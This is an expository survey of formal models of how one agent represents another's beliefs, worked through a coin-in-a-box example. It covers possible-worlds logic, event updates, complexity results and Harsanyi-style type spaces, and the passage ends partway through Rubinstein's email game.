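# Formal models of how one agent represents another agent's internal model

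## What it means to model another agent's model

To logicians, economists and computer scientists, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. An agent that deals with another often needs a model of what the other knows, believes and wants. Because the other agent has its own view of the situation, part of this model is a model of a model. The other's view may also include the first agent, so the nesting has no obvious end. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the formal treatment of this nesting to the game theory of the 1960s, which studied games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. Researchers in artificial intelligence later wrote programs that reason in the form "I believe that you believe that I believe". Psychologists call the human version of this ability *theory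 of mind*.

### A coin in a box

Ann and Bob look into a box and see a coin lying heads up. Ann leaves the room. While she is away, Bob turns the coin over, and nobody sees him. Ann still believes that the coin shows heads. Bob knows that it shows tails (knowledge, unlike belief, has to be true), and he knows what Ann believes. Ann thinks that she and Bob agree.

The coin story is related to the Sally-Anne task, a well-known test of theory of mind. In the version that *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) formalises, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble into her basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The child must then say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, and to reach it the child must realise that Sally did not see the move, as *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) explains. The child also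 needs what the 2013 paper calls a principle of inertia, that a belief persists until the believer comes to believe something contrary. Ann's belief in the coin story persists by the same principle. But the coin story also includes Ann's mistake about Bob, and the marble story needs no mistake of that kind.

A belief about the coin is *first-order*, and a belief about somebody's belief is *higher-order*. The order is the number of believers in the chain.

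| Order | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | believes heads (false) | believes tails (true) |
| Second | believes that Bob believes heads (false) | believes that Ann believes heads (true) |
| Third | believes that Bob believes that she believes heads (true) | believes that Ann believes that he believes heads (true) |

Ann is wrong about the coin and about Bob's opinion of the coin, but her third-order belief, which is about Bob's opinion of her opinion, is right. So we can't infer an agent's accuracy at one level from its accuracy at the level below, and a formalism must track each level to describe Ann fully. Her column, continued without end, is her *belief hierarchy*. The number of levels that a formalism or an agent tracks is its *nesting depth*.

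The depth of nesting can change what an agent should do. Suppose the story is now a game in which Ann must name the side that is up, and Bob wins if she gets it wrong. If Bob expects her to name the side she last saw, he turns the coin. If Ann expects Bob to think that way, she says "tails". If Bob expects that, he leaves the coin alone. Each extra level reverses the best move. Albrecht and Stone describe the usual solution, which is to cut the chain at a fixed depth. The modeller puts a simple guess at the bottom, such as that every action is equally likely, works out the best reply to it, passes that reply up one level, and repeats this to the top. This requires the odd assumption that each agent in the chain believes it thinks one step further than its opponent.

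Albrecht and Stone report that Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of this sort to a large body of human play in 2004 and found that people reasoned to an average depth of 1.5. De Weerd and colleagues tested artificial players in rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, and found no significant benefit from reasoning beyond depth 2. These results are specific to the games studied, and the human average also depends on an assumed distribution of depths in the population. Still, they suggest that a formalism that keeps two or three levels may lose little in practice.

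### What Ann does and what Ann believes

Bob could predict Ann's answer without considering her beliefs. Suppose he has watched her play the naming game fifty times, and in forty-eight of those games she named the side she last saw. He can predict "heads" from the count alone.

In this way Bob estimates Ann's *policy*, a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, for everything she may have observed. It can be written P(a | H), the probability of action a after a history H of observations. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) calls this kind of model *subintentional*. The crudest example gives equal probability to all of the other agent's actions. In a slightly better one, fictitious play, the modelling agent assumes that the other draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and learns that distribution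 by watching. An *intentional* model attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, and derives the policy from them.

The two kinds of model differ in how they handle change. If the prize starts going to the wrong answer, or if Ann glimpses the coin in a mirror on her way out, Bob's count of fifty games doesn't cover the new case. A model in which Ann believes the coin shows heads and wants the prize gives a prediction immediately. But it assumes that Ann chooses well given what she believes and wants, so if she is careless or tired, the count may predict better.

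Models of behaviour can, in principle, match models that attribute beliefs and preferences to the other agent. Any set of beliefs and preferences, together with a rule of choice, yields some policy, so a policy that covers every possible history could match the intentional model case by case. The general definition in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allows for this because every model of the other agent, with or without beliefs, contains a function from that agent's observations to probabilities over its actions. The advantage of modelling beliefs must therefore lie in predicting cases that nobody has observed yet and explaining those that somebody has. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, claims both advantages but leaves open how a theory of other minds built from observations can predict beyond them. Part of the answer is presumably that the observer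 assumes the other agent is rational where it lacks data, so its predictions are only as good as that assumption.

### Degrees of belief, evidence and choice

So far Ann has either believed heads or not. Many formalisms need finer distinctions, so they use probabilities. A probability here is a *degree of belief*, or credence, which measures how confident an agent is on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's credences over all the possibilities add up to 1.

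*Conditioning* is the standard rule for changing credences on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps: set to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Take a warier Ann, who comes back with credence 0.8 that the coin lies as she left it, 0.1 that Bob turned it over, and 0.1 that he took it away. She shakes the box (gently, so that the coin cannot flip) and hears it rattle:

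(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) → (0.8/0.9, 0.1/0.9, 0) ≈ (0.89, 0.11, 0)

Heads was eight times as likely as tails both before and after the rattle. Conditioning preserves such ratios, so if the unsuspecting Ann of the original story has a credence of exactly zero in tails, no multiplication can raise it. If she opened the box and saw tails, she would be observing something to which her model gave zero probability, and conditioning does not define how to update in that case. False beliefs held with certainty are therefore a recurring problem in this subject.

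To get from credences to actions, most of the theories use *expected utility*. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

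EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Under the theory, an agent should choose the act for which this sum is highest. Suppose someone offers the wary Ann a ticket for 70 dollars that pays 90 if the coin shows heads, and let dollars stand in for utility. Her credence in heads is now 8/9, so the ticket is worth 80 to her. Buying it has an expected utility of 10 and refusing has 0, so she buys. Bob knows that the ticket is worthless. To predict what Ann will do, he has to compute the sum with her probabilities and utilities. Only then can he compute another with his own to decide how to respond. An agent that can compute only with its own credences cannot conclude that Ann will buy the ticket and regret it.

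Now suppose Bob is the one selling the ticket. If he left the coin alone, he should expect to lose 20 dollars on the sale, but if he turned it, he gains 70. The offer is therefore evidence about the coin, provided that Ann models Bob as having beliefs. Say she thinks Bob would make such an offer one time in twenty if he had left the coin alone, and four times in five if he had turned it. Conditioning on the offer lowers her credence in heads from 8/9 to 1/3, so the ticket is worth 30 dollars to her and she doesn't buy it. If she instead treats the offer as an event unrelated to Bob's beliefs, she buys the ticket and loses 70 dollars.

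### Three questions for any formalism

The formalisms for nested models come from fields that seldom share a notation, and it helps to put the same three questions to each.

Formalisms differ in the object they use to represent the other agent's model. If Bob models only Ann's behaviour, the object is a policy. In other formalisms it is a set of possible situations that Ann cannot tell apart, a label that sums up her whole state of mind, a diagram of the decision as she sees it, or a complete planning problem with Ann as the planner. The choice of object limits what Bob can infer, so a policy lets him predict what Ann will say but not what she thinks *he* believes. Cuzzolin gives a more general definition of machine theory of mind, as learning a map from agents and their surroundings to models, where each model maps surroundings to "insights" such as an intention or an emotional state. He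 deliberately leaves the mathematical form of the insights open. Almost anything fits this definition, so it gives a designer little guidance on how to represent that Ann believes heads.

A model can describe a situation from the standpoint of the *modeller*, who writes down the whole description and need not take part in the situation, or from that of an agent inside it. The narrator of the coin story above had the modeller's standpoint and knew everything, including the state of the coin, both beliefs, and the beliefs about beliefs. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, call this the "god perspective" and object that no realistic observer of other people has it. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) makes the same distinction, between a system's designer, who knows the initial state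 and the actual effect of every action, and an agent inside the system, who may be unsure of both.

From Ann's own standpoint, the coin shows heads and the two people agree about it, and her version of the story does not include the true situation. Bob's version matches the narrator's, but he cannot be certain of this, since Ann may have looked through the keyhole. One response is to give up the idea that the agents share a model. In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023), each agent is sure to know only its own part of the overall model, and any overlap with another agent's part counts as coincidence. The third possible standpoint is that of an outside *observer*, who has to infer Ann's beliefs from her actions or from what goes on inside her, whereas the modeller stipulates them.

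Formalisms differ in what they cannot represent. The standard single-agent planning model treats other agents as random noise in the environment, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, so an agent that plans with it has no beliefs about anyone else's beliefs and cannot improve its picture of them, however long the interaction lasts. Other exclusions are less obvious. A logic in which agents have only knowledge cannot represent Ann's mistake, because knowledge is always true, so van de Pol and colleagues choose a logic of belief. Their agents are still idealised, because they have perfect insight into their own beliefs and believe every logical consequence of them. A formalism that stops at depth two cannot represent the third row of the table. Each of these exclusions makes the formalism simpler, so they are not always faults, but a user who does not know about them may mistake a restriction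 of the notation for a fact about the agents.

### Beliefs taken as given and beliefs that need earning

So far, this report has taken sentences like "Ann believes heads" for granted, as most formalisms do. Van de Pol and colleagues describe the essence of theory of mind as attributing mental states to somebody on the basis of observed behaviour. But the input to the problem they define is an initial situation, with everyone's beliefs already specified, and a series of events. The task is to decide whether some statement about beliefs is true at the end. The problem therefore concerns how beliefs change and takes the initial beliefs as given.

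A smaller family of theories addresses the prior question of when anyone is entitled to attribute beliefs to a system. For example, Ann could be replaced with a camera wired to a lamp that glows when the camera last saw heads. If Bob then covers the lens and turns the coin over, the lamp keeps glowing. In a formalism of the first family, a modeller can write "the device believes heads" and compute from there, because the mathematics doesn't require the attribution to be justified. The second family needs a criterion for whether the device has a false belief. The criterion may be a rule for reading beliefs off the device's physical states or, as in Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the success of predictions that treat the device as a believer.

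The difficulty extends beyond lamps to people. Cuzzolin notes that others' mental states are not directly observable, and doubts that realistic settings provide records of "true" mental states against which a learning system could check its guesses. Suppose Ann comes back into the room and says "tails". Two explanations fit her answer equally well: she may have seen Bob's trick in the mirror and want to win, or she may have seen nothing, still believe the answer is heads, and want to let Bob win.

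## Possible-worlds models of knowledge and belief

Logicians who take Ann's and Bob's beliefs as given need a single object that records them all, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any depth. The standard one is the possible-worlds model, which goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), where the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka interpreted knowing and believing in terms of the situations that an agent's information leaves open. In 1995 Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi published what became a standard treatment for groups of agents. Computer scientists and economists now work on these models alongside philosophers.

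### Worlds and arrows

A *Kripke structure*, named after the logician Saul Kripke, has three parts. There is a set of *worlds*, each of them one way things might be, which together make up the structure's *state space*. A *valuation* fixes which basic statements are true at each world. And each agent has an *accessibility relation*, which is easiest to picture as a set of arrows between worlds. An arrow of Ann's from w to v means that in world w she considers v possible. She believes a statement at w if it is true at every world that her arrows from w lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the rule in this form:

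M, w ⊨ B_a φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v with w R_a v

Here M is the structure, R_a is agent a's relation, and "M, w ⊨ φ" means that φ is true at world w of M. The rule for knowledge is the same, with K in place of B.

The coin story needs two worlds. In world t, the actual one, the coin shows tails. In world h it shows heads. There are four arrows:

- Bob has an arrow from t to t and an arrow from h to h.
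- Ann has an arrow from t to h and an arrow from h to h.

Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, draws the same structure for the Sally-Anne task, with a marble instead of a coin. To find out whether "Bob believes that Ann believes heads" is true at t, start with the outermost believer and work inwards:

1. Bob's only arrow from t leads back to t. So the sentence is true at t if "Ann believes heads" is true at t.
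2. Ann's only arrow from t leads to h. So "Ann believes heads" is true at t if "heads" is true at h.
3. The valuation makes "heads" true at h, so the whole sentence is true at t.

A longer sentence takes one step for each believer in the chain. "Ann believes that Bob believes heads" is true at t because Ann's arrow leads from t to h and Bob's leads from h to h, where the coin shows heads. The four arrows therefore determine every row of the earlier table and all the rows that would continue it. Ann's model is the part of the structure that her arrows lead into, which is h with its two loops, and no arrow leads from there back to t.

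A world has to settle more than the state of the coin. Suppose Bob suspects that Ann may have watched him through the keyhole. We then need another tails world, t′, in which she did. Ann's arrow from t′ leads to t′ itself, because there she knows what happened. Bob can't tell t from t′, so he has arrows from each of them to both. The coin shows tails in both worlds, and they differ only in what Ann believes. The more complicated the higher-order beliefs, the more such copies the modeller needs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any fixed, finite number of worlds is too small for some of them. (Infinite structures don't remove every such limit, since no universal structure for knowledge exists, as a later section explains.)

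### Why Ann has beliefs and not knowledge

Nothing so far restricts where the arrows may go. Each restriction on them corresponds to a principle about the agent.

| Principle | Formula | Condition on the agent's arrows | Do Ann's arrows meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | B φ → φ | Every world has an arrow to itself (reflexive) | No, t has none |
| Consistency | not B(contradiction) | Every world has at least one outgoing arrow (serial) | Yes |
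| Positive introspection | B φ → B B φ | If x leads to y and y to z, then x leads to z (transitive) | Yes |
| Negative introspection | not B φ → B(not B φ) | If x leads to y and to z, then y leads to z (Euclidean) | Yes |

Whatever an agent believes at a world is true at every world its arrows reach, so if the world has an arrow to itself, the belief is true there too. Transitivity gives positive introspection because any world two steps away is also one step away, so a statement that holds everywhere after one step holds everywhere after two. Together, the two introspection conditions mean that Ann has the same beliefs in every world she considers possible as in the world she is in, so she is certain of her own beliefs (the *coherence condition*).

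Logicians call the system with truth and both introspection principles S5. Its arrows form an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. Replacing truth with consistency gives KD45, the usual logic of belief. S5 can't describe Ann, because the truth principle would require an arrow of hers from t to t. She would then consider tails possible, so she would be unsure about the coin instead of wrong. The Euclidean condition would also require an arrow from h to t, making her unsure in both worlds. KD45 allows her original two arrows.

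Bob's position also requires belief. Hintikka observed that knowledge is *transmissible*: if Bob knows that Ann knows something, he knows it too. As Bolander points out, a transmissible notion of belief would make false-belief tasks impossible. Bob believes that Ann believes heads, so he would have to believe heads himself, which contradicts his belief in tails. The reverse principle, that an agent attributes all its own beliefs to everyone else, would also stop Bob from seeing that Ann is wrong. Ann happens to satisfy the reverse principle in the coin story, because she thinks the two of them agree about everything.

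If a model gives each agent S5 arrows for knowledge and KD45 arrows for belief, and agents believe whatever they know, then no agent can mistakenly believe that they know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Voorbraak. Suppose Ann believes that she knows a coin shows heads, when it actually shows tails. She doesn't know that it shows heads, because that is false. By negative introspection, she knows that she doesn't know it, and so she also believes that she doesn't. Her beliefs now contradict each other, which the consistency principle forbids. The logic therefore rules out Ann's situation, even though it seems possible.

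One of the assumptions must be dropped, and negative introspection for knowledge is a good candidate. Hintikka rejected it. On his account, a situation in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to its present one, but not vice versa, so the accessibility relation is not symmetric. Fagin and colleagues keep S5 for knowledge, which suits agents that draw every conclusion logic allows about their own information.

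### Common knowledge

Drivers rely on red meaning stop, on other drivers knowing this, and on those drivers knowing that everyone knows it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that many social practices depend on such *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No finite formula built from the individual K operators expresses the whole series, but it has a simple definition on a Kripke structure. A statement is common knowledge at w if it is true at every world reachable from w by following any number of arrows, including none, and switching freely between agents. For common belief, logicians usually require at least one arrow, because a group can share a false belief.

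In the coin story, heads is common knowledge before Ann leaves the room. Afterwards, neither heads nor tails is common belief, because Bob's arrow from t leads to tails and Ann's leads to h, where the coin shows heads. Every arrow from h leads back to h, so Ann believes that heads is still common belief between her and Bob. In the keyhole version, both agents believe tails at t′, but Bob doesn't believe that Ann does, so everyone can hold a belief without it being common belief.

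### Adding events

A Kripke structure describes a single moment. In the late 1980s, logicians began to study how knowledge changes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. The resulting logic models events in much the same way as situations. An *event model* consists of a set of possible events with arrows for each agent, where an arrow from e to f means that when e happens, the agent considers it possible that f is happening. Each event has a *precondition*, which must be true for it to occur, and a *postcondition*, which lists the facts it changes.

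The model of Bob's trick has two events. *Turn* has the postcondition that the coin shows tails, and *skip* changes nothing. Neither has a precondition. Bob's arrows lead from each event to itself, since he can tell the two apart. Ann's arrows lead from both events to *skip*, since she thinks nothing is going on.

The *product update* combines the old structure with the event model:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e whose precondition is true at w.
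- An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if it had one from w to v and also has one from e to f.
- The facts at (w, e) are those at w, except where the postcondition of e changes them.

Before the trick there is one world, s, where the coin shows heads and each agent has a loop. The update produces (s, turn), where the coin shows tails, and (s, skip), where it still shows heads. Ann's arrow from (s, turn) leads to (s, skip), because she had a loop at s and an arrow from *turn* to *skip*. Bob's leads back to (s, turn). This is the two-world structure from before, with (s, turn) as t and (s, skip) as h. Ann keeps her old belief because *skip* leaves the facts unchanged, so the update supplies the principle of inertia that the Sally-Anne task needs.

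The modeller, however, has built Ann's absence into the event model by hand. Bolander wants an artificial agent to be able to formalise such a story from an ordinary telling, matching each step to one action without any ingenuity. He finds standard event models not quite good enough for this, so he extends them with statements about who can observe and arrows that depend on conditions.

A more serious problem arises when Ann learns the truth. Suppose Bob says "It's tails", and the modeller treats this as a truthful announcement that both of them accept. The announcement's precondition is that the coin shows tails, so the update deletes h. Ann's only arrow from t led to h, so she now has none. By the rule for belief, she then believes every statement, including contradictions, because she has no accessible world where a statement could be false. This is the logical counterpart of the problem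 with zero credence. Bolander gives the same example with the marble, and his formalisations avoid the problem only because the stories contain no such announcements.

### How hard it is to work out what someone believes

van de Pol and colleagues ask how much computation this logic demands. They write the initial situation and the events of their belief-attribution problem as a Kripke structure and a sequence of event models, and prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The result holds even if the modeller marks a single actual world and all the arrows satisfy S5.

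The proof encodes a logical puzzle of the form "is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ ...?" as a question about nested beliefs. Each variable has its own agent. The updates produce a group of worlds for every assignment of truth values to the variables, and agent i's arrows run between groups, so following one can change the value of xᵢ. "For every xᵢ" becomes "agent i believes", and "there is an xᵢ" becomes "agent i considers it possible". An efficient method for belief attribution would therefore also solve every puzzle of this form efficiently.

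But the worst case may be rare, so van de Pol and colleagues also look for features of the input that make the problem manageable when they are small. They consider seven: the number of agents, the size of the preconditions, the number of events per action, the size of the statement, its order, the number of basic facts and the number of actions. Only one combination turns out to be both sufficient and free of unnecessary restrictions. If the number of events per action, e, and the number of actions, u, are both small, an algorithm can solve the problem in a time proportional to eᵘ times a polynomial in the size of the input. The reason is that each action can multiply the number of worlds by e. Ten actions with four events each can turn one world into about a million, and checking a statement on a structure is easy only relative to the size of the structure. Keeping just one of the two small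 doesn't help, even if the number of agents, the size and order of the statement, and the size of the preconditions are small as well. (Two further combinations remain open.)

The order of belief does not determine whether the problem is tractable. The problem is already NP-hard, and so very probably intractable, for first-order statements such as "Ann believes heads". When e and u are small, it is tractable whatever the order. This contradicts the common assumption in cognitive science that theory of mind is hard to compute because of chains of "I think that you think". People do find such chains difficult, but van de Pol and colleagues suggest that working memory limits could explain this. Whether e and u are small in everyday life is an empirical question. Bolander's versions of the false-belief tasks need at most four events per action, but those tasks are deliberately simple.

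Hu (2025), however, reports in a doctoral thesis on *epistemic planning* (planning that takes knowledge and belief into account) that existing approaches often scale poorly with the number of agents or the depth of nesting. The two findings are compatible because a planner has to search for a sequence of actions, whereas van de Pol and colleagues supply the sequence. Deeper nesting also takes more computation in some planners because they store beliefs as a list of sentences instead of a structure of worlds. With five agents, there are 125 possible chains of three believers for each basic fact.

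### Agents with limited depth

If real agents track only a few levels of nested knowledge, the logic can include that limit. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each agent a depth at each world. An agent knows a statement if it is true at all accessible worlds and the agent's depth is at least the number of nested knowledge operators in the statement. An agent of depth 1 can know that Bob knows the coin shows tails, but not that Bob knows that Ann knows it. The language also has statements about depth, so one agent can reason about another's depth or be unsure of it.

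This makes the agents more realistic, but it doesn't reduce the modeller's computation. Deciding whether any structure satisfies a given statement remains PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, as it is in S5. Announcements make it harder to check a statement on a given structure. In the ordinary logic of public announcements, every agent understands every announcement, and each announcement can only delete worlds. Agents of limited depth may not understand an announcement, so Arthaud and Rinard keep two copies of the worlds, one in which the announcement happened and one in which it didn't. An agent too shallow to understand the announcement can't tell the copies apart. The structure can double with each announcement, and checking becomes NP-hard.

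Arthaud and Rinard tried simpler rules, which gave worse results. An announcement uses up some of a listener's reasoning depth. If the modeller subtracts this depth from every agent, an agent who can't follow the announcement loses all its knowledge, even of the simplest tautology, which they call *amnesia*. If the modeller updates only the agents who can follow, the others may still learn facts that only the deeper agents should have learned.

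The muddy children puzzle shows how a depth limit affects agents' reasoning. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone wants to wash. With two muddy children, each reasons that if its own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and gone to wash at once. With three, each has to imagine another child going through that argument. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child can work out that it is muddy only if it has depth at least k − 1 and knows that it does. Their sufficient condition also requires the child to know that some other muddy child knows itself to have depth at least k − 2, and so on down the chain. A child who can follow the whole argument may therefore still fail to reach the answer if it doubts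 that the others can follow their parts.

### Perfect reasoners and a view from above

In a Kripke structure, every agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If φ follows from Ann's beliefs, then φ is true at every world where all her beliefs are true. These worlds include every world her arrows lead to, so she believes φ. She also believes every tautology, however long. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*, and it means that Bob can never use the model to predict that Ann will miss a consequence of her own beliefs. A limit on depth removes only part of the problem, because an agent of depth 0 still knows all the tautologies that contain no K.

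Hintikka recognized the difficulty in 1962 and replied that the logic describes what an agent could defend given what it knows. In the 1970s he proposed admitting "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions the agent hasn't noticed. Jago argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) that both replies fail. If the arrows can lead to worlds where logic breaks down arbitrarily, Ann's beliefs need not obey any principle, so the model needs restrictions, and it isn't obvious which. Other logicians require that an agent also be *aware* of a statement before it counts as explicitly believing it. The later discussion of agents who lack each other's concepts covers this approach.

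Belief in a Kripke structure is also all or nothing. An accessibility relation cannot record that Ann finds heads eight times as likely as tails. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked 100 people to watch a player hunt for keys in a maze and rate statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". People gave graded answers. The judgements of a model that applied epistemic logic with full knowledge of the boxes correlated with the human ratings at 0.64, against 0.92 for a model that inferred probabilities from the player's moves. The participants couldn't see into the boxes, so some of that gap reflects this difference in information rather than the lack of degrees of belief.

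In the structures above, the modeller draws the arrows and marks t as the actual world. Bob can't mark t as the actual world if he suspects that Ann looked through the keyhole. Bolander and Andersen proposed *multi-pointed* models to represent such a perspective in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (2011). As Bolander explains in *Epistemic planning*, a planning agent can't always point to the actual world, but it can mark the set of worlds it considers possible. A statement then holds from its perspective if it is true at all the marked worlds. Bob marks t and t′. From his perspective the coin shows tails, but neither "Ann believes heads" nor its negation holds, because she believes heads at t and tails at t′.

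This works for Bob because the actual world is among those he has marked. Ann marks only h, which is not the actual world, but her model is consistent and she cannot detect the error from it. If Bob then announces "tails", the event's precondition is false at the only world she has marked. Under the definitions van de Pol and colleagues use, the event is not applicable to her model, so she has no updated model to continue from. Marking several worlds represents an agent's uncertainty, but not the possibility that the agent is mistaken. Van de Pol and colleagues wrote in 2016 that logicians had proposed several ways to represent a fallible agent's own perspective but had not settled on one.

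## Types and hierarchies of belief

Economists needed degrees of belief, which a Kripke structure leaves out. When two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs, each firm's best price depends on the probability it assigns to each level of its rival's costs. It also depends on what the rival believes about the firm's own costs, and on what the rival believes the firm believes. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" and blamed it for the slow progress of the theory of such games. Writing out even a few steps of the regress is impractical. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over costs, a second-order belief is a distribution over such distributions, and with n players, each player has (n − 1)² second-order beliefs.

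Harsanyi's solution was to give each player a *type*, a label for everything private about that player, including payoffs, resources and beliefs. Each player knows its own type and has a probability distribution over the types of the others. Because a player's type determines its beliefs, a belief about another player's type includes a belief about that player's beliefs.

### Unfolding a type

A *type space* for Ann and Bob has a set Θ of basic facts (here, heads or tails), a set of types for each of them, T_a and T_b, and for each a function from types to beliefs. Ann's function is

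β_a : T_a → Δ(Θ × T_b)

where Δ(X) stands for the set of all probability distributions over X. If Ann is of type t, then β_a(t) is her joint belief about the coin and Bob's type. A state of the whole model is a triple: a fact, a type of Ann's and a type of Bob's.

Suppose Bob either left the coin at heads or turned it to tails, and Ann, outside the door, may have heard a scrape. She is uneasy if she heard one and calm if she didn't. Bob doesn't know whether she is uneasy or calm.

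| Type | Belief |
|---|---|
| Calm Ann | 3/4 that Bob left the coin at heads, 1/4 that he turned it |
| Uneasy Ann | 1/2 that Bob left the coin at heads, 1/2 that he turned it |
| Bob who left the coin | certain of heads; 3/4 that Ann is calm, 1/4 that she is uneasy |
| Bob who turned the coin | certain of tails; 1/2 that Ann is calm, 1/2 that she is uneasy |

These four rows fix beliefs of every order. For calm Ann, the first three are:

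1. Her credence in heads is 3/4.
2. She gives probability 3/4 to Bob's being certain of heads and 1/4 to his being certain of tails.
3. With probability 3/4, she thinks, Bob is certain of heads and gives 3/4 to her having a credence of 3/4 in heads and 1/4 to her having a credence of 1/2. With probability 1/4, he is certain of tails and divides his belief evenly between those two credences.

Calm Ann therefore expects Bob, on average, to assign a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 11/16 to her being calm. One more substitution from the same table gives her fourth-order belief, and no order of belief requires a new row. The type space is in effect a Kripke structure with weights on the arrows.

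Harsanyi wrote the description from the standpoint of one player, j, using functions that all the players know "in j's opinion". Later users mostly write type spaces from the modeller's standpoint and assume that every player knows the whole structure. This change is harmless when the players are right about one another, but Ann in the original coin story is not. A standard type space also gives every agent beliefs at every order, even orders a person would never reach, so it can't represent someone who stops at depth two.

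### A space that holds every hierarchy

The table above leaves out most of the beliefs Ann might have. She could have a credence of 0.6 in heads, or think that Bob knows about the scrape. A small type space may omit types that a larger one contains, and the omission can change the predictions. For example, *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) describes a method of solving games that admits more solutions as the modeller admits more hierarchies. This raises the question of whether one type space contains every possible hierarchy.

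Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, built one from the bottom up. They start with the set S of basic facts and add a level of belief at a time:

X₀ = S,  T_k = Δ(X_{k−1}),  X_k = X_{k−1} × (T_k)ⁿ

T₁ contains every possible first-order belief. X₁ pairs each fact with a first-order belief for each of the n players, T₂ contains every possible belief about those combinations, and so on. Many sequences with one belief from each level make no sense as one person's beliefs, and Mertens and Zamir keep only the coherent ones. A coherent player is certain of its own beliefs, which is the coherence condition from the possible-worlds models. Its beliefs at different levels must also agree. If Ann's first-order credence in heads is 3/4, her second-order belief, which covers both the coin and Bob's belief about it, must also give heads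 a total probability of 3/4.

Mertens and Zamir then prove that the construction never gets stuck, because every coherent stack of k levels extends to a coherent stack of k + 1. They also prove that an infinite coherent stack determines exactly one probability distribution over the facts and the other players' *entire* stacks. If T is the set of all such stacks, then, up to a relabelling that preserves the structure,

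T = Δ(S × Tⁿ⁻¹)

A type is therefore a belief about the facts and the others' types, which is how Harsanyi used the word. His definition looked circular because it defined types in terms of beliefs about types, but the theorem shows that something satisfies it. The proof assumes that S is compact, a topological condition that every finite set meets.

*Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1993, reprinted 2023) instead constructs the same space by first building all the infinite hierarchies, including incoherent ones, and then imposing coherence. Coherence has to be common knowledge, because Ann's own hierarchy could be coherent and still give some probability to an incoherent Bob, who has no type in the finished model. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) uses the term *hereditarily coherent* for a hierarchy that meets this requirement,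 meaning that it is coherent and gives probability only to hierarchies that are themselves hereditarily coherent.

Mertens and Zamir's T is the *universal type space*. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* explains that "universal" means every type space maps into the universal one in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. The map takes each type to its hierarchy of beliefs. Two types that differ in name but agree at every order map to the same point, so moving to the universal space removes only duplicates. Later authors weakened the topological assumption, and Heifetz and Samet, in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, removed it. Without topology, however, some coherent hierarchies correspond to no type. A theorem of Brandenburger and Keisler, discussed later, rules out complete models for some other languages of belief.

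*Data as Commodity* (2025) calls the universal space the correct general answer but "useless for computation", because even with two possible facts the second level consists of distributions over a continuum. In practice, modellers therefore use small pieces of it. A piece is *belief-closed* if, at every state in it, every agent gives probability 1 to states that are also in it. In Kripke terms, no arrow leads out of the piece. In the original coin story, where t is the true state and h is the state Ann imagines, the sets {h} and {t, h} are belief-closed, but {t} isn't, because at t Ann is certain of h.

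Mertens and Zamir justify the use of small subspaces with an approximation theorem. Any belief-closed subspace of the universal space can be approximated as closely as one likes by a finite belief-closed subspace. "Closely" here means with nearly the same beliefs on some finite number of levels.

### Almost common knowledge

Agents can have nearly the same beliefs on a great many levels and still have reason to act differently. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his *electronic mail game*. In a version with weather, Ann and Bob must each stay at home or go to the beach. The weather is bad with probability 0.6. Each gets 1 if both stay at home in bad weather or both go in good weather. Anyone who goes alone gets −2, whatever the weather. In every other case, a player gets 0.

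Only Ann sees the forecast. If it is good, her computer automatically emails Bob's, his confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer sent, and that number is their type.

If the good forecast were common knowledge, both could go to the beach in confidence. Now suppose that Ann, sensibly, stays at home in bad weather, and work upwards from the bottom:

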